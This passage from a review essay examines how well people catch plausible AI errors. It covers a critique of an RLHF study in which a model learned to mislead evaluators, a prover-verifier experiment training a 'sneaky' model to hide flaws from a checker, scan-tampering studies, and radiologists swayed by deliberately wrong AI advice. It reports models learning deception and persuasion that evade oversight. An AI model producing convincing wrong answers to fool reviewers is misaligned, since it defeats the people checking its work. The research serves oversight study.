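In most QuALITY cases, then, the model could be right only by luck, and the scorer could not detect correct answers, so the model had little to learn except persuasion. Chandna and colleagues consider these faults major bugs that any developer would try to avoid. They are less certain about programming, where they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect.

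The researchers re-ran one setting, QuALITY with the general scorer. They gave the full story to both the model and the scorer, which required a switch to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also instructed the model to reason before answering. With these changes, the model could earn its reward by answering correctly, and its accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

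Chandna and colleagues attribute the original "reward hacking", in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information, but a further run complicates this explanation. When they restored the missing-information faults but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The older model or the older instructions must therefore have played a part.

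Chandna and colleagues' definition also leaves out persuasiveness, which matters to a reviewer because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat. They did not show any of the new answers to people. Even in the corrected run, 28% of answers were wrong, and those may have been harder to catch than the earlier errors.

Still, the corrected training probably did more good than harm. Suppose people missed 47% of the wrong answers before training, as they did in the original experiment. Of 100 answers, 51 would be wrong and people would miss about 24 of them. After training, only 28 would be wrong, so people would have to miss 85% of them to miss the same number.

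In their reply, in the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the scorer by design, to imitate a real judge who has too little time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that companies without the budgets of the largest laboratories still face the problem. They maintain that the model's deception was unintended because they never told it to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

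Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and point out that the earlier research it drew on gave its judges other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The defence is more convincing for the scorer than for the model, because many busy people approve a document without opening its sources, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions whose answers it has no access to.

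The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. After training, the evaluators caught fewer of these models' errors on the same questions, so two wrong answers to one question can differ greatly in how often people catch them. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that standard RLHF (training on human ratings) has this effect, or that the effect would be similar in size in a deployed system. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, which they distinguish from the ratings of paid annotators.

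The faulty setup may fairly represent some medical systems. For example, an AI might draft radiology reports without access to the patient's earlier scans and learn from raters who read the drafts but never open the images. It would often have to guess whether a nodule had grown, and the raters would reward the guess that read best. The selection model predicts disguised errors when, as in this example, an AI cannot do the task and its checkers cannot tell.

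### Rewarding a model for convincing wrong answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested how subtle a model's errors become when a developer deliberately trains for subtlety. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct. Half the time the prover played a "helpful" role and was rewarded for solutions that were correct and convincing. The rest of the time it played a "sneaky" role and was instructed to include a subtle flaw.

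In the version that worked best, the reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem. A sneaky solution earned:

- V′ if it was wrong and more convincing than average
- −V′ if it was right and more convincing than average
- −1 if it was no more convincing than average

After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included earlier provers' solutions, so tricks that had worked before became less useful and the prover had to find new ones.

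Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. In one, the prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A solution from a later round calculated how much paint two flatmates needed for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from that error. GPT-4's step-by-step grades showed the same trend, with the worst step in a wrong solution staying bad while the average step improved. Some late errors were still obvious, though, such as a solution from the same stage of training that relied on November having 11 days.

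People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions also fell from round to round, but this evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice could also have affected their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

Their main study was much stronger, with 75 people, random assignment and almost 16,000 judgements under a 45-second limit. However, it left out the sneaky solutions. In this study, the helpful prover's work became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end of training, people could check it as well as they could check the original model's work, and it was correct far more often.

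The same study tested a prover that had learned from correct answers alone. It solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Developers who avoid human ratings by training on checkable answers may therefore create a different problem for reviewers. Reviewers at least have an obvious reason to query an unintelligible solution, unlike a polished wrong one. In Wen and colleagues' comparable test on QuALITY, the unconvincing explanations mostly left evaluators unsure.

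Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with no assigned role on the verifier's score alone, the closest of their experiments to ordinary RLHF. Human accuracy did not differ significantly across three rounds. But the data came from the flawed pilot, and the researchers compared models from the end of successive rounds rather than the model before and after training. The result therefore provides little evidence on whether approval training disguises errors.

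A stronger verifier was harder to fool. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's computing power, some attacks could still fool it until the fourth round of training. At a hundredth, no attack succeeded after the initial round within the training time allowed. This agrees with the finding on medical rubrics, where a strong AI grader kept undeserved credit from growing. It also limits what the sneaky prover can show about ordinary models, because explicitly rewarding the prover for being wrong produced subtle errors only while the verifier could still be fooled.

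### Medical images generated to look real

Evidence on practising specialists comes from a different kind of system, the image generator. Developers train many image generators against a second network that tries to tell generated pictures from real ones. This training aims only to make the pictures look real, so they test how well experts detect output optimised for appearance.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) gave three radiologists 80 lung scans to diagnose without telling them that an AI had added cancers to some scans and removed them from others. The radiologists had between two and seven years of experience and spent about ten minutes on each scan. They were right in 59 of 60 readings of the untouched scans, but the added cancers fooled them 99.2% of the time and the removals 95.8%. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was noise at the site of one removal.

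The researchers then explained what they had done and asked the radiologists to find the alterations in 20 more scans. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), the added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. The warning raised detection from about 1% to 40% for additions and from about 4% to 13% for removals. Suspicion also led one radiologist to label four of ten untouched sites as altered, while recognising none of ten removals.

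The gap between additions and removals makes sense because an added tumour gives a warned reader something to examine, while a removed one leaves ordinary-looking tissue and no reason to look there. For a similar reason, an AI draft that omits a finding may be harder to catch than one that invents a finding, though this experiment did not test drafts.

Later studies asked specialists to tell wholly synthetic images from real ones. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts*, ten radiology specialists and five orthopaedic surgeons sorted 30 real and 30 synthetic knee X-rays, knowing that some were fake but not how many. The radiology specialists averaged 59.4% accuracy and the surgeons 65.25%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

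*Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* found that cardiologists did no better than chance at telling synthetic maps of blood flow in the heart from real ones. None of the nine participants had heard of the type of AI that made the images, and their accuracy rose by about 20% on a second attempt. Unfamiliarity may explain part of their difficulty, and if so, practice could help.

In the most recent large test, which Tordjman and colleagues published in Radiology in March 2026, 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries viewed 264 X-rays (AuntMinnie, *Can you spot a 'deepfake' x-ray?*). Half were real, and the rest came from ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, or RoentGen, a model that specialises in chest X-rays. Only 41% of the radiologists suspected that some images were fake before the researchers told them (Particle.news, *Deepfake X-Rays Can Fool Radiologists and AI,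 Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). Once they knew, their accuracy averaged about 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

The 41% is the share of radiologists who became suspicious, not the share of images they caught, so comparing it with the 75% doesn't show how much the warning helped. A radiologist who suspected one image may have accepted dozens of others. The wide range of individual scores matters more for oversight, because a department that relied on one reader could have almost no protection or quite a lot.

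AI models were not a dependable substitute for radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that GPT-4o identified 85.1% of images correctly in the set that included images it had generated, but 75.5% in the RoentGen set. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 56.5% correctly in the GPT-4o set. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* reports that Tordjman and colleagues have since released a collection of real and fake images with quizzes, which other radiologists could use to practise.

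These studies show that specialists can miss nearly all of the fakes when they have no reason to suspect any. They provide less evidence about how well specialists review an AI's report, because a radiologist who doubts a report can check the image, but here the image itself is false. The nearest clinical parallel is an AI that sharpens scans, like the one that added loops of bowel to a patient's CT. The studies also didn't test crude fakes for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the failure came from realism and how much from readers not looking for forgeries.

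### Models that stopped declining to answer

A model can also make plausible errors more often if it attempts questions it would once have avoided. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared older and newer models from several families. The newer models were larger and had received further training, partly with human feedback. They got more answers right, but they were also much more likely to give a sensible-looking wrong answer, whereas the older models had often avoided the question. On difficult questions, people checking the answers frequently overlooked these errors.

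A model can become more accurate and still give more wrong answers. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but a reviewer has 15 more wrong answers to catch. Finding them means checking the model's answers, whereas anyone could recognise an evasion.

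Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty low enough for reviewers to trust the models and save their attention for harder questions. Even on easy questions, the models made some errors and people missed some of them. Schellaert concluded, in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that supervision by users is not the solution, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results.

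This evidence cannot isolate the effect of approval training because size, data and training methods all changed between the older and newer models. Discouraging evasive replies would by itself produce much the same pattern. The people who checked the answers were also not experts reviewing work in their own profession.

The models are also now old. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures from systems released in 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these as anecdotal. Developers have since shown that they can change how often models avoid answering. GPT-5-mini declined many factual questions that o4-mini got wrong. The 2024 results are best read as a record of what happened when developers rewarded models more for answering than for admitting ignorance.

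*The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, a newsletter article, describes a later study that measured how much of a model's error came from random variation between attempts at the same question. That share grew as models reasoned for longer, and on the hardest questions it was greater for larger models. The article treats random errors as harder to catch, which is doubtful because a reviewer who ran the model twice would often see two different answers and know that something was wrong. A mistake that training had reinforced would be more likely to appear both times.

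## Psychology experiments on fluency, rare errors and visible failures

Reviewers may miss a model's error because of how the error looks or because of how people check things in general. Psychologists have studied four habits that could affect whether reviewers catch such errors. People become more careful after they notice a failure, miss things that rarely occur, check less when checking takes effort, and find even wrong explanations persuasive when they are fluent.

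The experiments on noticeable failures and fluent explanations concern plausibility itself. Rarity accompanies plausibility but is a separate factor, because it makes people miss errors whatever the errors look like. Effort is partly a separate factor and partly a result of plausibility, because a plausible error usually takes longer to find. Most participants in these experiments were lay people, although the best medical experiment on rarity used radiologists.

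### Failures that people notice

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automated checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and remained confident in their work. Some who missed a defect had run generic checks that could not expose it, and others had seen evidence of it but misread it.

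The same people reviewed both kinds of error, as a clean test requires. But a failed check warns users before they read any code, so the experiment mainly compares errors that trigger an alarm with errors that don't. The equivalent in radiology would be software that blocks a report from being filed, rather than a report with an obvious error, such as a third kidney.

An obvious error may also change how a person treats the next output. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Another said they rarely looked through an agent's work unless it wasn't working. The interviews don't show whether the extra care lasts beyond the failure that prompted it.

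Experiments with older automated aids suggest that the effect can spread to other decisions. In two studies of target detection, some participants had an aid that made mistakes only on difficult trials, while others had one that made them only on easy trials or on both. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, explains that an error stands out when people could easily have done the task themselves, and that the first failure a person sees has a particularly strong influence on later use. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures affected people's trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did.

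A plausible error doesn't lower a reviewer's trust in an AI system if she accepts it, because she remembers it as a success. Suppose two systems each make ten errors in 100 radiology reports. One makes obvious errors, and a radiologist notices nine of them, so she concludes that the system is wrong about 9% of the time. The other makes plausible errors, and she notices only three, so she estimates its error rate at 3% and sees less reason to check its reports.

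Greater suspicion does not always improve performance. In the target-detection studies, people whose aid failed on easy trials did worse overall, presumably because they rejected good advice along with bad.

A larger and more recent experiment raises doubts about whether errors on easy tasks especially damage trust. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

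The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which such errors lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy. People's opinion of a system can therefore fall without much change in how much they rely on it.

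Anthis and colleagues showed participants every failure, so they did not compare noticed errors with unnoticed ones. Their result suggests that people respond mainly to how many errors they have seen. Plausible errors would still affect people's responses less, because people don't count errors they have accepted. The bids also measured willingness to use the tool, not care in checking its work.

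People can come to trust an AI because of outputs they cannot check. In the railway study, Müller found that participants praised the AI for marking people who were too far away for the participants to see. The AI raised no false alarms in that experiment, so the praise was deserved, but participants would have had trouble recognising a false alarm at that distance.

### Errors that rarely occur

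People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues with the first study of it in visual cognition research. In their simulated baggage screening, published in 2005, people made errors on 7% of trials with a target when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Most of the errors were misses.

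*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar pattern among specialists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the everyday work of 14 breast radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in that work only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything unusual about an inserted case while reading it. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers.

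The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible to specialists, since each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers and seven were found by all six.

False alarms, unlike misses, were less common in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures give a criterion, c, of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists needed more evidence before flagging a case when cancers were rare. Sensitivity, d′, was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 against 1.8. However, Evans and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which rarity did not reduce readers' overall ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones, so the change in criterion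 is better supported than the drop in sensitivity.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated than they were in the clinic, so motivation is unlikely to explain their better performance. They also point out that making cancers common in ordinary screening would be a cleaner experiment but impractical, since radiologists would notice at once.

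Psychologists disagree about why the effect occurs. When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes the misses to lapses of attention. In another experiment, people caught these mistakes once the researchers let them correct their last response, so some misses may come from answering too quickly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce.

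One type of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players spotted it in 92% of cases. They spotted the 30 rarest items, each present less than 0.15% of the time, in only 27% of cases. Differences in how easy the items were to see could explain some of this gap. If the same holds for AI errors, a reviewer who often corrects wrong measurements might still overlook an anatomical structure the first time an AI invents one.

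The effect also appears when people have help from a computer. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people used advice from an AI to match faces, and their answers became biased when mismatched faces were less common. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) gave participants a computer aid for finding cancers in mammograms. Correct prompts reduced misses, but participants missed a large proportion of the cancers when the prompts were wrong.

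Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a more accurate model's errors, because they have fewer to find. Suppose they missed AI errors at the rates in the baggage experiment. In 1,000 outputs from each model, they would miss 35 of 500 errors if the model is wrong half the time, 16 of 100 if it is wrong 10% of the time, and 3 of 10 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The most accurate model is still much safer, but between the first model and the last, errors fall fifty-fold and missed errors only about twelve-fold.

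Approval training can make errors rarer and more plausible, and either change could explain why reviewers miss a larger share of errors afterward. Wen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by showing evaluators many wrong answers from both before and after training.

### The cost of checking

People also decide how much checking is worth doing. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when they were rushed, when little was at stake and when the AI had already done well. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this kind of decision mathematically and cites experimental evidence from Vasconcelos and colleagues that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

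In Lijo's model, a draft contains an important error with probability q. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is:

- s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error. Correcting an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs someone c minutes later. A reviewer who knows these values and wants to minimise the total time spent should check only if q is above a threshold, q†:

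- q† = κ / (c − R)
- best checking time = κ × ln(q / q†)

The share of all drafts that pass with an error is then q† for any model error rate above the threshold. In that range, a better model saves the reviewer time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through. Once the error rate falls below the threshold, the reviewer stops checking and every error gets through, though there are few of them.

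In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find and ten to correct, but wastes 600 minutes if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The table applies the model to that example and to a hypothetical plausible error that takes 20 minutes to find.

| AI's error rate | Average time to find an error | Best checking time per draft | Drafts passed with an error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
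| 10% | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.85% | 42% |
| 10% | 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 3.4% | 34% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 8.5% to 42%, but no more errors get through. If the errors instead become harder to find, the reviewer spends longer on each draft and still passes four times as many wrong ones. In this model, plausibility does harm by raising κ, even if the reviewer uses their time as well as possible.

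In the model, unnoticed errors also weaken later checking. If the reviewer underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, m times as many errors get through. A radiologist who has noticed only three errors in ten, and so estimates a 10% error rate at 3%, would pass errors in about 2.8% of drafts instead of 0.85%.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The reviewer tended to check either everything or nothing, so its behavior did not exactly match the model's predictions. People may respond less directly to a stated error rate, since the face-matching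 study found no advantage in telling participants how accurate the AI was.

Making checks easier should help if effort is the obstacle, but people may use the saved effort to finish sooner. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in the agent's long record of its steps. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

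### Explanations that persuade

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, which a reviewer might hope to use to catch mistakes. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works with 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, or both.

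Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. These averages combine very different results for claims that ChatGPT judged correctly and claims that it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
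| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time, while people with no help got 51% of the same claims wrong. Those who read the explanations spent similar amounts of time on right and wrong ones. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

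Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. For the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, the argument against was that Neptune has 14, as if this were a contradiction. Showing both sides reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, as did showing an explanation alongside the passages, but neither made people more accurate overall than the passages alone.

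The experiment had no condition in which people saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the explanation and how much from the verdict alone.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

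People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, even compared with wrong answers that had no explanation. An explanation with a visible flaw can therefore serve as a warning instead of persuading people. Of the experiments on explanations with lay participants, this one comes closest to comparing obvious and plausible errors. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers used naturally occurring contradictions instead of adding them to matched explanations, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

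In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several types of explanation for problems that participants were unlikely to be able to solve. They showed 25 high-school graduates per condition an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The last column of the table shows sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two percentages.

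| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations and reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about four, so it carried some information. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lowest with the two-sided explanation (40.9%). Compared with no explanation, the two-sided explanation raised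 acceptance of right answers by about seven points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about seven. The summary of the reasoning had the same two effects, but smaller. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of four or seven points could be due to chance.

Participants' ratings of helpfulness were unreliable. They rated 83% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model had written the arguments after the answer was produced. Similarly, in the face-matching study, people relied on the AI more when it also showed its estimate of how similar two faces were, but they were no better at rejecting its wrong advice.

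### From lay participants to experts

Experts know things that most of these participants didn't, so different errors seem plausible to them. A lay reader may doubt an explanation of heart disease only if it contradicts itself, while a cardiologist can also notice when it conflicts with medical knowledge about the heart. The experiments on explanations probably overstate how often specialists would accept the same wrong answers, but not necessarily how often they would accept errors that fit the norms of their own field.

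Palod and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of explanations may depend on what people already know. When participants said they already knew how to solve a problem, they judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% correctly with arguments on both sides. When they did not know how to solve it, they judged 46.7% correctly with no explanation and 56.7% correctly with arguments on both sides. Presenting both sides may therefore distract people who can check an answer, even though it helps those who cannot. However, few participants knew the solutions, and they reported their knowledge themselves. Trials with physicians test more directly how experts respond to fluent explanations.

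Knowledge helps less when errors are rare. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had 5 to 30 years of experience, and they still missed more cancers when cancers were rare. But they were searching images for disease, which is a different task from checking an AI's draft for mistakes.

Laboratory conditions may also make lay participants more suspicious than experts are at work. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were wrong. A clinician who has seen a system fail only a few times in months of use has less reason to expect a mistake in the next report, and usually has other patients waiting.

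## Image-reading experiments with wrong AI advice

Several research groups have knowingly given radiologists or pathologists wrong AI advice and recorded how the specialists responded. In mammography, the wrong advice misled specialists in about a third of cases in one experiment and in most cases in others. It misled pathologists far less often. Almost all of the wrong advice was believable, so the experiments provide little basis for comparing believable errors with obvious ones.

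### Scores shifted by one category

The Milan experiment is the most relevant because its AI errors were designed to be believable. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology recruited six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience. AuntMinnieEurope reports that each radiologist read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first unaided, then with an AI's BI-RADS-style scores, and finally with both scores and heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's scores by one category without telling the radiologists.

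In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's score before making a decision. They followed the wrong score in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). In the other half, they gave their own score first and then saw the AI's. They changed their answer towards the wrong score in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). Committing to an answer first gave them little protection here, though Pesapane and colleagues still recommend it as part of a safer workflow.

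The second figure is better evidence that the AI changed anyone's mind, since some radiologists who "followed" a score they had seen first might have given the same answer without it. It may understate the AI's influence, because the 180 readings include some in which the radiologist's first answer was already wrong. The radiologists' unaided accuracy on the unaltered cases was about 86%. If their first answers in these readings were equally accurate, they abandoned roughly 39% of their correct answers.

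Less experienced radiologists were more susceptible to wrong AI advice. When the AI's score came first, the least experienced pair followed 41.7% of the wrong scores and the most experienced pair 30.0%. When the AI's score came second, they followed 38.3% and 28.3%. But each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting person could account for the first gap, which was 25 readings against 18.

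The test conditions also differed greatly from ordinary screening. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate. Pesapane and colleagues present the result as a demonstration that wrong advice sways radiologists, not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

The main limitation in comparing plausible and obvious errors is that every altered score was off by exactly one category, so the experiment cannot show whether the radiologists missed the errors or deferred to the AI. Suppose the researchers had also changed some 2s to 5s. If the radiologists had followed 5% of those scores, the 36% would reflect how hard it is to recognise a one-category error. If they had followed 30%, it would mostly reflect deference to the AI.

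### Whether radiologists reject larger errors

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, found a much steeper drop in accuracy. The radiologists were in three groups, with average experience of 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Even the most experienced group chose the right category less than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one.

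These accuracies pool all 12 wrong suggestions, whatever the size of the error. They don't measure how often the radiologists followed the AI, since some of their wrong answers may have differed from its suggestions. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion for every mammogram, so there is no unaided score for the same 12 cases, and some of the drop could come from those cases being harder.

Comparing this experiment with the one in Milan also can't tell us about error size. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before its first mistake. The two experiments also used different mammograms and outcome measures. Any of these differences could explain why wrong advice misled radiologists about a third of the time in one experiment, while radiologists in the other gave wrong answers in most of the affected cases.

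One experiment did vary the size of the error. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, had 92 radiologists score both breasts in 15 mammography cases. The radiologists believed they were using a real AI, but the researchers had written its suggestions. Of the 30 suggestions, 22 were right, six were wrong by one category and two were wrong by two categories. Half of the wrong suggestions were too high and half too low.

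| Experiment | Radiologists | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | All 92 | 78% | 28% |

The radiologists' largest average errors occurred on the two breasts where the AI was off by two categories. They could still have rejected these large AI errors much more often than small ones, because following a larger mistake produces a larger error. For example, if 70% of radiologists adopt a suggestion that is one category too high and the rest are right, the average error is 0.7 categories. If only 40% adopt a suggestion that is two categories too high and the rest are right, the average error is 0.8.

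The result does suggest that two-category errors were not obvious enough for nearly everyone to reject them. But only two cases had such errors, and every participant saw each one at the same point in the sequence. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cases to compare small and large errors systematically.

The researchers deliberately kept large errors rare, because real systems make fewer of them and because they worried that many big mistakes would destroy the radiologists' trust and lead them to ignore the AI. They assumed that experts notice large errors and become more careful afterwards. This assumption is reasonable and fits the psychology experiments on visible failures, but it led the researchers to leave out most of the evidence that could have tested it.

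A better version of the experiment would show different radiologists the same mammogram with an AI score that was off by one, two or three categories, and compare how often they followed it. This would still use the size of the error as a stand-in for its plausibility, though a two-category error on an ambiguous mass might be more believable than a one-category error on a textbook cyst.

### What experience and scepticism change

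Experience seems to help, though the evidence is uneven. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average bias score on these was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, but more than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so there may have been too few specialists to detect a difference.

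In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read cases with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. In one example, the correct estimate was "low" and the deliberately wrong one was "intermediate", a mild and believable error. The trainees chose the right management for 84.0% of cases with correct estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Their BI-RADS accuracy fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Experience had an effect even within residency, as early-stage trainees accounted for much of the decline in diagnostic accuracy, while advanced trainees stayed about as accurate.

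Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether scepticism protects radiologists from wrong AI advice. Before reading the images, some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, while others watched a positive video, a balanced one or none. The videos made no significant difference to their errors.

Disagreeing with the AI more often would not have helped either. When the radiologists in that study disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time, because most of the suggestions were right. They needed to identify which suggestions to doubt, and a general warning did not help them do that. Taking more time may have helped a little. Radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion and still gave the correct score spent an average of 89 seconds on the case, compared with 79 seconds overall. But harder cases also take longer, so the extra time may not have caused the better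 answers.

### Cancers the AI leaves unmarked

An AI system that marks suspicious areas can also err by leaving a cancer unmarked. Unlike a wrong BI-RADS score, which appears on the screen, a missing mark gives the radiologist nothing to question.

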